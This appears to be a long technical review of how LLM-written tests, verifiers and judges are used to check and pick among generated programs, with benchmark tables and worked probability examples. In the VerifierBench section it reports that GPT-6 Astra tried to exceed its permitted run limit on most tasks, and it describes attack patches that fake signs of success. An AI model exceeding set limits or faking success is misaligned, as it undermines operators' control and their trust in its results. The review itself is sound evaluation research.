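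*Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) builds a repair loop on such properties. One model proposes properties and varied inputs, the interpreter finds violations, and the model that wrote the program receives the simplest failing input. On 100 LiveCodeBench problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B was right 87.0% of the time when verifying and 63.0% when writing programs. These are different tasks, and a correct verdict is easier to reach by luck than a correct program.

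Models also write poor properties. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes a study in which many were false or trivial, such as requiring the output to have the right type.

### How often the expected outputs are right

An assertion is a line in a test that compares the actual output with the expected one. *DeCon* (2025) reports that 62.4% of the assertions that four older models wrote for HumanEval were incorrect. A model also used a few worked examples to write properties, which are conditions that any output must meet, and these flagged more than 64% of the incorrect assertions.

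Training can considerably improve the expected outputs that models write. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the interpreter runs every program on every test. A program counts as correct if it passes the dataset's own tests. If all the correct programs pass a generated test, the test earns a reward for each wrong program that fails it. If any correct program fails the test, the test loses reward for each wrong program that passes it.

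The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in percent.

| Benchmark | Tests right, before | Tests right, after | Programs right, before | Programs right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 72.8 | 91.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| CodeContests | 43.8 | 86.0 | 25.6 | 32.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7 | 81.4 | 33.5 | 40.5 |
| LiveBench | 27.8 | 73.3 | 36.4 | 47.5 |
| CodeForces | 20.7 | 82.3 | 7.3 | 12.1 |

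On CodeForces, the trained model got 82% of its tests right but solved only 12% of the problems. A model can therefore give the right output for particular inputs without being able to write the program. This is encouraging for checking work that is too hard for the checker to do. But the share of correct tests is weak evidence of how useful they are, since a model can get more tests right by choosing easier inputs. Wang and colleagues designed their reward to discourage this, but in one of their shorter training runs, wrong programs still passed 36.5% of the correct tests.

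### How often the tests expose bugs

A test finds a bug only if its input triggers the bug and its expected output is right. Prasad and colleagues measured these two requirements separately on 170 faulty programs that passed between 50% and 95% of their reference tests. The model was given either the task alone or the task with the faulty program, in which case it had to write a test that the program would fail. UTGen is their method for training models to write such tests. The figures are percentages of tests.

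| Model and condition | Input exposes the bug | Expected output is right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, task only | 26 | 57 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with faulty program | 40 | 41 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, task only | 25 | 47 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, with faulty program | 52 | 48 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained with UTGen | 56 | 59 | 35 |
| GPT-4o, task only | 24 | 57 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, with faulty program | 55 | 60 | 33 |

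Prasad and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models find it harder to predict the right output for inputs that expose bugs. As a 7-billion-parameter model got better at choosing such inputs, the share of its expected outputs that were right fell from 57% to 41%. But GPT-4o and the larger Qwen model chose much better inputs without getting fewer outputs right, so the trade-off may mostly affect weaker models. Even GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote a useful test only a third of the time.

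Poor tests can be worse than none. After three rounds of repair, Qwen2.5 32B had fixed 45% of the 170 programs using tests from its UTGen-trained version, 33% using only its own written criticism, and 23% using tests written from the task alone. A test that misses the bug can end the repair too early, and a wrong expected output can lead the model to break working code. But the three smaller models in the experiment did better with tests written from the task alone than with no tests.

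Models show a similar weakness when they write tests for programming contest problems. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), Qwen3-32B scored 52.2% on programs that give wrong answers but only 21.2% on programs that run too slowly. Exposing slow programs usually requires large, carefully built inputs. The paper reports that human experts did substantially better than the best models tested.

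*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) studied faults that standard tests could plausibly miss. Deriving expected outputs from a written specification helped detect these faults, but the resulting tests were still unreliable, and somebody had to check the expected outputs.

### Tests that copy the program's mistakes

Developers often ask a model to write tests for existing code. If the code has a bug, the model may mistake the faulty behavior for the intended behavior and write a test that passes only if the bug is present. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a model that had read the buggy code asserted that a result should be false, but asserted that it should be true after reading the correct code.

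*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that the expected outputs in tests for 24 Java repositories also mostly captured what the program did rather than what it should have done. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a later study in which writing tests from faulty code lowered the tests' fault detection from 25% to about 14%.

Common measures of test quality can hide this. A test that is written to accept the faulty output will pass, and it also counts toward coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute. A team that relies on these two measures will therefore mistake it for a good test. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* reports a moderate correlation between coverage and bug detection when models write tests from correct code, but cautions that coverage of buggy code may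 be a poor guide to whether the tests will catch the bug. On real Python bugs, *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found that tests by models and by people had nearly equal coverage but differed dramatically in how many faults they detected.

One remedy is to withhold the program from the model. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) gave five models a written requirement for each of ten real Java bugs, without the code. The models' expected outputs agreed more with the requirement than with the buggy program. The test was small, and it favored the models because the researchers wrote each requirement by looking at how the fix changed the program's behavior, so the requirement directed the models to that behavior.

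Hiding the code has a drawback, because Prasad and colleagues found that models choose much better inputs when they can see the faulty program. Their prompt asked for a test that makes the program fail, so the model had less reason to treat the program's behavior as intended. The smaller Qwen model's drop in correct outputs could still come partly from copying the program's mistakes, as well as from harder inputs. One compromise is to show the model the code while it chooses inputs and hide it while it states the expected outputs, but the experiment does not test this.

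### Ten assertions and a pass mark

Small error rates add up when a program has to pass every assertion. Suppose a model writes ten assertions, each right with probability 0.95 independently of the others, and any wrong one rejects a correct program. The chance that all ten are right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

so the tests reject 40% of correct programs. With the 91.6% accuracy that Wang and colleagues' model reached on MBPP, ten independent tests would reject 58%.

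The 40% is an average over many tasks. If every correct program for a task returns the same output, they all fail a wrong assertion. Writing more programs then doesn't help, because a correct one can pass only if the test is corrected or replaced.

A verifier can instead lower the pass mark. The table shows the effect for two kinds of wrong program, assuming that a wrong assertion never matches a wrong output. The first kind gives a wrong answer on each input with probability 0.2, and the second gives a wrong answer on exactly one of the ten inputs.

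| Assertions a program must pass | Correct programs rejected | Accepted, if wrong on 20% of inputs | Accepted, if wrong on one of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 40% | 6% | 0% |
| At least 9 | 9% | 27% | 63% |
| At least 8 | 1% | 56% | 93% |
| At least 6 | Under 0.1% | 93% | Over 99% |

Accepting programs despite a single failure keeps most of the correct ones but also lets through most of those with one narrow bug. This rule can't distinguish a program that failed because of a narrow bug from a correct program that failed because the assertion was wrong.

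Taking a vote on each expected output is a better use of extra computation. If a model predicts each output three times with independent errors, the majority is right 99.3% of the time, and the ten assertions reject only 7% of correct programs even when a program must pass all ten. However, the chance of accepting the program that is wrong on 20% of inputs rises from 6% to 10%, because some of the wrong assertions had been rejecting it by accident.

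Prasad and colleagues used this kind of vote. The model predicted each output eight times, and they discarded the test unless one answer won more than half of the votes. Without this step, Qwen2.5 7B repaired 26% of a broader set of 325 programs, down from 38%.

Real errors are correlated, however. A model that misreads the task will make the same mistake in several assertions and in repeated predictions. If all ten assertions are right or wrong together, the tests reject only 5% of correct programs instead of 40%, but neither voting nor lowering the pass mark will prevent those rejections.

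### What more tests can do

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, measured the effect of voting with up to 100 tests. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CodeRM-8B, to write tests. They compared it with two general models on programs for HumanEval Plus, a version of HumanEval with more reference tests. Each test contains a set of input–output pairs, and a program passes only if it gets every pair right.

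Their published error rates are consistent with the accuracy and F1 scores beside them (F1 combines precision and recall) only if the rates are the share of accepted programs that are wrong and the share of rejected programs that are correct. The table converts these to the percentage of wrong programs that were accepted (false acceptance) and the percentage of correct programs that were rejected (false rejection).

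| Model writing the tests | False acceptance, one test | False rejection, one test | False acceptance, 100 tests | False rejection, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 70 | 21 | 30 |
| CodeRM-8B | 7 | 50 | 18 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 42 | 18 | 25 |

A single test rejected about half of the correct programs, even when CodeRM-8B wrote the test. Voting cut that to 21% but more than doubled the false acceptances. Overall accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, but the share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose, from 11% to 16%. A single test may therefore suit someone who can easily generate more programs and wants the accepted ones to be correct, while voting is better for someone who has only a few programs or wants to avoid throwing good ones away.

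CodeRM-8B did worse than the 70-billion-parameter Llama with one test but better with 100. Ma and colleagues suggest that it writes more varied tests, which would make its errors less likely to coincide. They also found that more tests help most on hard problems. Giving those problems a larger share of a fixed number of tests brought only a small further gain, up to about half a point on MBPP Plus.

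Tests that are too unreliable to accept or reject a program can still show which of two programs is better, because a wrong test usually fails both. Wang and colleagues worked out when this holds. Let *p<sub>u</sub>* be the share of tests that are right, *p*<sub>01</sub> the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and *p*<sub>00</sub> the chance that it passes a wrong test. A correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one, so the expected difference between the shares of tests that the two programs pass is

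$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

If μ is positive and the tests are independent, adding tests makes the correct program almost certain to win. If μ is negative, adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to win. In the training run mentioned earlier, *p*<sub>01</sub> was 36.5% and *p*<sub>00</sub> was 9.1%. With those values, μ is positive if more than about one test in eight is right.

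Tests need to be much more accurate for tasks with yes-or-no answers. A wrong test expects the wrong one of the two answers, so a wrong program passes it whenever the program makes a mistake on that input. If the program makes mistakes on a share *e* of inputs, μ becomes *e*(2*p<sub>u</sub>* − 1), which is positive only if more than half of the tests are right. A model that misunderstands another kind of task can cause a similar problem, because its tests may expect the same wrong outputs that its program gives.

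### Agents that write a complete verifier

A list of inputs and outputs is often not enough to check a patch in a real repository. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to write a program that accepts every valid solution to a task and rejects the rest. Of its 222 tasks, 47 are bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified. The others require an agent to call the right tools or to bring a simulated environment, such as a shop's order system, into the right state.

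For each bug fix, the agent receives the issue and the repository but not the reference patch or its tests. It has up to 90 minutes to write a verifier, and it can run code and try the verifier on its own patches. The researchers then freeze the verifier, which can also run the repository's code, and test it on hidden patches. Across the 47 tasks, the hidden set contains 190 correct patches (the reference patches and valid variants of them) and 444 wrong ones. The wrong ones include partial fixes, subtle errors, patches that break something else, and 94 attacks that either exploit gaps in the checks or fake signs of success.

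The score is the percentage of correct patches accepted plus the percentage of wrong patches rejected, minus 100. Always giving the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect verifier scores 100. Scores can be negative because a crash or timeout receives no credit. The table shows selected code results from the main comparison, in which all 19 models used the same agent software.

| Model | Correct patches accepted (%) | Wrong patches rejected (%) | Score |
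|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 79.5 | 97.5 | 76.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.3 | 97.5 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 93.2 | 66.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4 | 95.6 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.5 | 95.6 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0 | 93.6 | −6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3 | 69.9 | −25.9 |
| Average of 19 models | 40.2 | 90.6 | 30.8 |

Every model was worse at accepting correct patches than at rejecting wrong ones. A high rejection rate alone doesn't show that a verifier is good, because one that rejects everything also rejects every wrong patch. Verifiers written by 17 of the 19 models accepted none of the attacks, but one of those models was GPT-5.1, whose verifiers accepted no correct patches either. The gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra is too small to rank them, given only 47 tasks and one verifier per task.

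The false rejections were concentrated in particular tasks, as we would expect from the ten-assertion calculation. In records for nine models, covering all three types of task, verifiers that rejected every hidden solution produced 88% to 96% of the false rejections. In a separate run, GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accepted all the valid solutions on 123 of the 222 tasks, none on 76, and some on 23.

Yin and colleagues read some of the failed verifiers to find out why they failed. In one task from Django, certain database queries referred to the wrong model. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier that rejected any patch to a file named `__init__.py`, apparently to stop patches from tampering with the tests. But Django also keeps ordinary source code in such files, and all four hidden correct patches changed one, so the verifier rejected them before running any code. Three other verifiers that GPT-6 Astra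 wrote for the same task did not have this rule, and they accepted all four correct patches and rejected all ten wrong ones.

The agent had tested the faulty verifier by writing a correct patch to a different file, `query.py`, and fixing several technical problems until the verifier accepted it. The agent also confirmed that the verifier rejected a wrong patch and an empty one. None of these tests checked the rule about file names. More patches to `query.py` would not have exposed the fault, and neither would more wrong patches, since a verifier can reject a wrong patch for a bad reason.

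Other agents never saw their verifier accept a correct solution. Agents had 20 runs in total for both exploring the environment and testing the verifier. When GPT-6 Astra used more reasoning effort, it tried to exceed this limit on 77 of the 127 tasks that allowed runs, up from 4. Its score still rose by 3.8 points on code, but fell by 5.4 points on tasks with a simulated environment.

Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain particular failures, so the cases don't show how common each cause is. They recommend tracing every condition in a verifier back to the task and testing it on a correct solution that differs in some permitted way, such as a fix in another file. They have not measured how much this would help.

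Sometimes the task doesn't specify which changes are allowed. For another Django issue, all four of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers required an old internal function, `trim_docstring`, to remain, and rejected correct patches that replaced it with a standard Python function. Yin and colleagues did not count this as an unjustified check, because the available materials don't fully specify whether the old function must remain for compatibility. Running the patch can't settle that question either.

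## Choosing among many candidate programs

A language model often solves a programming problem in some attempts but not most. For example, in *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's code-davinci-002 write 100 programs for each HumanEval problem. A single program was correct 47.0% of the time, but at least one of the 100 was correct for 92.1% of the problems. Always picking a correct program when there is one would nearly double the success rate without improving the model.

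Most methods for picking one follow the same procedure:

1. Sample many programs for the same task.
2. Run them on some inputs.
3. Discard programs that fail a test, or group programs that behave alike.
4. Submit a program from the group that looks best.

The interpreter does only step 2. Step 3 needs either expected outputs or an assumption about which behavior is likely to be right. Some selectors don't use the interpreter. JURIST, for example, has a judge compare the programs' text.

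### Filtering and grouping by behavior

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes an early large-scale system for selecting among candidate programs, which DeepMind built for programming contests. The researchers submitted at most ten programs per problem, however many the model wrote. They first ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed. This removed about 99% of the programs but could still leave tens of thousands.

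To narrow down the remaining programs, the researchers had a second model write new inputs without expected outputs. They ran the programs on these inputs and grouped the ones that produced the same outputs. They then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. They suggest this works because correct programs tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many ways.

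Agreement among the programs' outputs substitutes for a known correct output. With ten submissions, one can still be correct if the largest group is wrong, but a programmer who wants one answer gets only one attempt. Grouping programs by output also works less well on tasks with several valid outputs, because correct programs may end up in different groups.

*Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (2022) states a similar idea as a formula. Its method, MBR-Exec, borrows minimum Bayes risk decoding from machine translation, which picks the candidate with the lowest expected error. Averaging over the sampled programs gives

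$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y}\sum_{y'}\ell(y,y')$$

where ℓ measures how much the execution results of *y* and *y′* differ. Suppose that ℓ is 0 when two programs return the same results on every input and 1 otherwise. With *N* programs, a member of a group of size *g* then has a total loss of *N* − *g*, so the method picks a program from the largest group.

### Multiplying programs by tests

CodeT adds expected outputs to this vote, and the model that writes the programs also writes the tests. Chen and colleagues remove the example tests from the problem description so that the model can't copy them. They run every program on every test and put programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group. The group's score is

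$$\text{score} = (\text{number of programs}) \times (\text{number of tests they pass})$$

which is also the number of program–test pairs in the group that agree. CodeT submits any program from the group with the highest score.

CodeT gives the example of a task to square a number. Two programs pass the same three tests and score 6, while a third passes four tests and scores 4. Counting only the tests passed would favor the third, but CodeT also considers agreement between programs, so it ranks the other two higher.

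The table shows results for code-davinci-002, in percent. The last column is the share of the possible improvement that CodeT achieved, where a perfect selector would score 100%.

| Benchmark | Programs per problem | One program correct | CodeT's pick correct | At least one correct | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 92.1 | 42 |
| MBPP | 100 | 58.1 | 67.7 | 84.5 | 36 |
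| APPS, introductory | 50 | 27.2 | 34.6 | 59.4 | 23 |
| APPS, interview | 50 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 23.0 | 17 |
| APPS, competition | 50 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 12.1 | 4 |
| CodeContests | 1,000 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 13.9 | 11 |

CodeT helped least on problems the model rarely solved. When only one program in a hundred is correct, few others produce the same results, and the model probably also writes worse tests for these problems. The scores come from a 2022 model, but current models have the same difficulty on problems they rarely solve.

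Chen and colleagues also tested a version of AlphaCode's grouping with the same inputs that CodeT used. It picked a correct program for 55.1% of HumanEval problems and 62.0% of MBPP problems. CodeT did 10.7 and 5.7 points better, a lead that must come from the expected outputs and the way CodeT scores them. With a weaker model, CodeGen, grouping by outputs alone picked a correct program for 27.3% of HumanEval problems, slightly below the 29.7% from taking a single program, while CodeT reached 36.7%. The model's own expected outputs were often wrong, but they clearly added useful information that grouping alone lacked.

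### How CodeT can pick the wrong group

Suppose a model writes nine programs to return the median of a list, and eight tests for them. For even-length lists, three programs correctly average the middle two values, and six return the larger of the two. Three tests use odd-length lists, and all nine programs pass them. Four tests use even-length lists and expect the average. The eighth test also uses an even-length list but expects the larger middle value, because the model made the same mistake in this test as in the six programs.

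| Programs | Number of programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the middle two values | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| Return the larger middle value | 6 | 4 | 24 |

CodeT submits a wrong program, even though the interpreter ran everything correctly and seven of the eight tests are right. Without the eighth test, the group of wrong programs would score 18 and lose. A single test based on the same misreading as these programs is enough to change the choice, and running the same tests again would give the same result.

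Ranking the groups by tests passed would pick a correct program here, but in the squaring example it would pick the lone program that CodeT rejects. Neither rule is reliable in general, because programs can agree when they are all correct or when they share a mistake, and the selector can't distinguish the two cases.

CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently and that wrong programs rarely agree by chance. This example breaks both assumptions. They are reasonable for careless slips, such as stopping a loop one step early, but much less so when a task description is easy to misread, since the same model reads it every time.

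The same agreement can also be used to check the tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) runs a model's tests against its candidate programs and discards the tests that the results mark as invalid. In the median example, a method that trusted the larger group of programs would discard the four tests that expect the average and keep the faulty test.

Running CodeT can take a lot of computation. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026), which used it as a baseline, allowed up to 500 generated tests per problem on HumanEval Plus but only 100 on LiveCodeBench, where problems and solutions are longer and generating tests took much more computation. The harder problems therefore got fewer tests, though they probably needed more. The model was also prompted to write only assertions, without explanations or problem-solving. A model that could first reason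 about each expected output might write better tests, so the baseline may understate what CodeT could do with current models.

### The accuracy of an accepted program

A simpler selector accepts any program that passes its tests. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are correct, *t* the rate at which correct candidates pass, and *f* the rate at which wrong ones pass. As in the formula for the generation–verification gap, the chance that an accepted program is correct is

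$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

The table shows what happens to 1,000 candidates when the tests pass 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones.

| Share correct before testing | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Accuracy of an accepted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 190 | 80 | 70% |
| 2% | 19 | 98 | 16% |

The tests are equally good in all three rows. Passing them multiplies the odds that a program is correct by *t*/*f*, which is 9.5 here. If only 2% of the candidates for a problem are correct, the odds start at 1 to 49, so a program that passes is still about five times as likely to be wrong as correct. For an accepted program to be 90% likely to be correct, the tests would have to pass no more than about 0.2% of wrong programs, rather than 10%.

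Sampling until a program passes makes it more likely that some program will pass, but doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. If the samples are independent, a program that passes on the hundredth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the first.

Across a set of tasks, accuracy can fall with more attempts. Suppose that half of the tasks have 20% correct candidates and half have 2%, with the same tests as before. After one attempt per task, 54% of the accepted programs are correct. With unlimited attempts, every task eventually gets an accepted program, but only 43% of those programs are correct. Accuracy falls because the easy tasks mostly get an accepted program early, so later accepted programs increasingly come from the hard tasks.

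Whether to keep sampling depends on the penalty for a wrong program. If each correct program earns one point and each wrong one loses a point, two attempts per task give the highest average score in this example. With six or more attempts, the average is negative. If there is no penalty for wrong programs, it is always worth trying again.

### Resampling with imperfect tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested these effects on HumanEval and MBPP in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the benchmarks' original tests as the verifier, then checked the programs that passed with the larger test suites of HumanEval Plus and MBPP Plus. They sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

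Weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong. Some models were so much worse that, even after passing the original tests, their programs were correct less often than a single untested program by GPT-4o. In symbols, resampling cannot let a weaker model match a stronger one if

$$P_{\text{strong}}(\text{correct}) > P_{\text{weak}}(\text{correct}\mid\text{passes})$$

however much computation the weaker model gets.

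Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and therefore write fragile programs that happen to pass. That may be true, but their main result could arise without it, simply because weaker models write fewer correct programs. Suppose correct programs always pass and wrong ones pass 10% of the time, whichever model wrote them. Then 99% of accepted programs are correct for a model that is right 90% of the time, compared with 81% for a model that is right 30% of the time. Showing that the weaker model's mistakes are also harder to catch would require comparing how often each model's wrong programs pass on the same tasks.

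The researchers also varied the penalty for a wrong program from zero to eight times the benefit of a correct one. With a realistic penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they did not penalize computation. For some weak models, the best number was zero, because any program they submitted was too likely to contain a bug.

Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, which suggests that better tests for those tasks would help more than sampling more programs. The experiment used tests written by people, and Stroebl and colleagues leave open what happens with tests written by a model.

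The limit also depends on how the selector works. A proof checker that never accepts a wrong program has *f* = 0. A selector that compares the passing programs, as CodeT does, can use differences that a selector accepting the first passing program ignores. The formula for a single program doesn't apply to it, but shared mistakes can still lead it to choose a wrong program. Stroebl and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the results of ranking stopped improving as the number of candidates grew.

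The same calculation applies when researchers sample many solutions and train on the ones that pass, a common way to build training data. If 2% of the samples are correct and the tests have the error rates in the table above, 84% of the training examples will be wrong. The share of wrong examples is highest on the hardest problems, where developers most want more examples.

Among programs that passed the original tests, the wrong ones were less readable on every measure that Stroebl and colleagues tried. For instance, the wrong programs followed the requested naming conventions less often. A judge that reads the programs might therefore get some information about correctness from style alone, but a judge that favors tidy code could also choose a tidy program that is wrong.

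### Adding a reading score to the tests

A judge might notice a missing case that no test covers, while a test can expose an error that a judge overlooks. Suppose the tests pass 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct programs that pass and 30% of the wrong ones. Requiring both then lets through 76% of correct programs and 3% of wrong ones. If 20% of candidates are correct, the share of accepted programs that are correct rises from 70% with tests alone to 86% with both. If only 2% are correct, it rises from 16% to 34%.

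The improvement shrinks if the judge tends to miss the same bugs as the tests. If the judge accepts 60% of the wrong programs that pass the tests, the accuracy is only 76% when 20% of the candidates are correct. The improvement therefore depends on how well the judge does on programs that have already passed the tests, rather than on all programs.

LEVER was an early selector that combined reading code with running it. It trains a single verifier on the task, the program and the program's execution results, then uses it to rerank the candidates, according to *Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking* (2025). Such a verifier can learn from examples when to trust an execution result, but combining the inputs makes it harder to tell how much of a good choice comes from reading the program and how much from running it.

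In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) separated these contributions enough to compare them. They had a 32-billion-parameter coding agent attempt each issue in SWE-bench Verified 26 times, then tried several ways to pick one patch for each issue.

The execution-based selector has a second agent write ten tests for each issue. It also runs the project's existing regression tests, which check that a patch hasn't broken anything that used to work. It keeps only the patches with the best regression result and scores each one by the number of new tests it passes.

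The "execution-free" selector is a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the issue, the patch and the record of the agent's work, and returns the probability that the patch is correct. The combined selector keeps only the patches with the highest probabilities and adds each one's probability to the number of tests it passes. Since the probability is between 0 and 1, it mainly decides between patches that pass the same number of tests.

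| How the patch was chosen | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4 |
| Reading the patch alone | 37.6 |
| Reading the patch and the agent's record | 42.8 |
| Regression tests and new tests | 43.7 |
| Reading, plus regression tests | 47.4 |
| Reading, plus regression tests and new tests | 51.0 |
| Perfect choice among the 26 patches | 64.4 |

Reading and testing did about equally well, and the combination scored more than seven points higher than either alone. Neither method came close to choosing perfectly, but the combination achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over a single attempt.

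Over half of the improvement from running code as well as reading it came from the regression tests. These raised the score from 42.8% to 47.4%, and the model's own tests added another 3.6 points. Each project's programmers had already written the regression tests and their expected outputs, so part of the benefit of running code here came from their knowledge of what the project should do.

Like SWE-RM, the reading selector is given the agent's record, which includes the results of any code the agent ran. Without the record, the selector resolved only 37.6% of issues, about three points more than a single attempt. Jain and colleagues attribute much of the drop to losing the agent's thoughts, which the selector may rely on too heavily. In one incorrect attempt, for example, the selector paid most attention to passages where the agent said its fix worked. But removing the record also removes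 the tool results, so the drop doesn't show whether the thoughts or the results mattered more.

### Ties and misleading tests

The execution-based selector often could not tell patches apart. A test can affect the choice only if some candidates pass it and others fail, but for most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, so they passed even before the fix. Many others failed on the correct patch, mostly because the tests contained bugs or raised errors.

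Some tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. Jain and colleagues call these toxic tests. They push the selector toward a wrong patch, which is worse than a tie that another method could break. Toxic tests were rare overall, but they made up as much as 10% of the tests for a small group of issues.

This is probably why it helped to let only the patches with the best reading scores compete on tests. A wrong patch that gains from a toxic test can't win if it was already excluded for its low reading score. The rule raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%, but that is a difference of only six of the 500 issues, so the evidence for the rule is much weaker than the evidence for combining reading and tests at all.

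Writing more tests was often a better use of computation than writing more patches. Going from 16 to 21 patches per issue raised the share of resolved issues from 47.6% to 48.4%. Keeping 16 patches and running the testing agent five more times raised it to 49.3%, usually with less computation. The differences are again small, but they are consistent with the fact that generating more candidates doesn't help if the selector can't distinguish correct ones from incorrect ones.

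### Showing the test results to the judge

A judge could read a program along with its test results, or it could give its verdict without seeing them, and a formula could then combine the verdict with the results. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Verilog's equivalent of a test suite is a testbench, which feeds signals into a simulated circuit and checks the outputs.

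Nine models each wrote ten candidates for every problem in two benchmarks, VerilogEval-v2 with 156 problems and ResBench with 56. The selector then worked as follows:

1. A 4-billion-parameter model writes testbenches from the problem description, with similar examples to help it, but without seeing any candidate.
2. A simulator runs every candidate, and the selector groups those with identical results.
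3. A judge, trained from the same base model, reads each candidate three times without seeing the results. Its score is the share of readings that end in a "yes".
4. Each group receives 0.6 times its test pass rate plus 0.4 times the highest judge score among its members.
5. The selector takes the group with the highest total, then the candidate in it that the judge scored highest.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the nine models.

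| Method | VerilogEval-v2 | ResBench |
|---|---|---|
| Single program | 54.0 | 53.2 |
| CodeT, with the generator's own tests | 54.7 | 58.7 |
| CodeT, with tests by GPT-5 | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| Generated testbenches only | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Judge only | 62.8 | 63.1 |
| Judge shown the test results | 60.6 | 63.7 |
| Judge and tests kept separate | 65.1 | 68.3 |
| Perfect choice among ten | 71.3 | 77.8 |

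Keeping the judge separate from the test results worked better than showing it the results for all nine models on both benchmarks, by about 4.5 points on average. On VerilogEval-v2, the judge that saw the test results did worse than the judge alone. Yang and colleagues read some of its reasoning and found that it tended to approve candidates that passed and reject those that failed, even when the test was wrong.

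It made sense for the judge to use the test results only as part of a score, because discarding every candidate that failed would have thrown away about half of the correct programs. When checked against the benchmarks' hidden testbenches, the testbenches accepted 12.8% of wrong programs on VerilogEval-v2 and 6.6% on ResBench, but they rejected 47.3% and 49.6% of correct ones. About a fifth of the testbenches didn't compile, which may explain some of these rejections.

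On VerilogEval-v2, correct programs passed 52.7% of the time and wrong ones 12.8%, so passing multiplied the odds that a program was correct by about four. If a generator is right 20% of the time, only about half of its passing programs would be correct. These rates are averages over many problems and generators, so they could be quite different for a particular problem.

Yang and colleagues support their design with a result from information theory. Let *Y* be whether the program is correct, *E* the test results and *R* the judge's original verdict. If the judge revises its verdict to *R′* using only *R* and *E*, then

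$$I(Y;E,R') \le I(Y;E,R)$$

where *I* is mutual information, which measures how much the quantities after the semicolon reveal about *Y*. Revising a verdict can't add information that the original verdict and the test results didn't already contain.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove judges should never see test results. A judge that sees a failure can recheck the relevant line of the program and find something it missed the first time. The inequality doesn't cover this case, because the new verdict also depends on the program. The experiment is also limited, because the researchers had trained the judge without test results and changed only its prompt. A judge that had learned when to distrust a test, as LEVER did, might do better. More reliable tests might also change the outcome.

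### How much the two kinds of evidence overlap

Grouping candidates by their test results corrected one of the judge's weaknesses. Among pairs of programs that passed every hidden test for the same problem, the judge scored the two programs differently in 15.3% of pairs on VerilogEval-v2 and 27.4% on ResBench, sometimes even when they were identical character for character. Giving each group one score prevents these differences from deciding which of two equally good programs' groups wins, though they still affect the choice within a group.

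The judge in turn helped where the tests gave no information. In about 60% of cases on VerilogEval-v2, the testbenches gave all ten candidates the same verdict, and the combined selector did about as well as the judge alone (79.4% against 78.5%). When the testbenches did separate the candidates, the combined selector scored 43.7%, the judge alone 40.3% and the tests alone 33.8%. The first set of problems was easier, so the scores are comparable only within each set.

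Errors in reading and testing were not independent, however. Yang and colleagues looked at 533 cases with at least one correct and one wrong candidate. The tests picked a wrong candidate in 38.1% of them and the judge in 24.8%. Both failed in 16.1% of cases, compared with the 9.4% expected if their errors were independent.

A vague problem description could mislead both the tests and the judge. Joint failures were most common (25.8%) for finite-state machines, which are circuits that move between a fixed set of states. Their descriptions often leave out details such as which signal value triggers a reset. The tests may assume the wrong value, and the judge may then endorse a program that makes the same assumption. But some problems are hard for both, and that alone would produce more joint failures than if the two failed independently.

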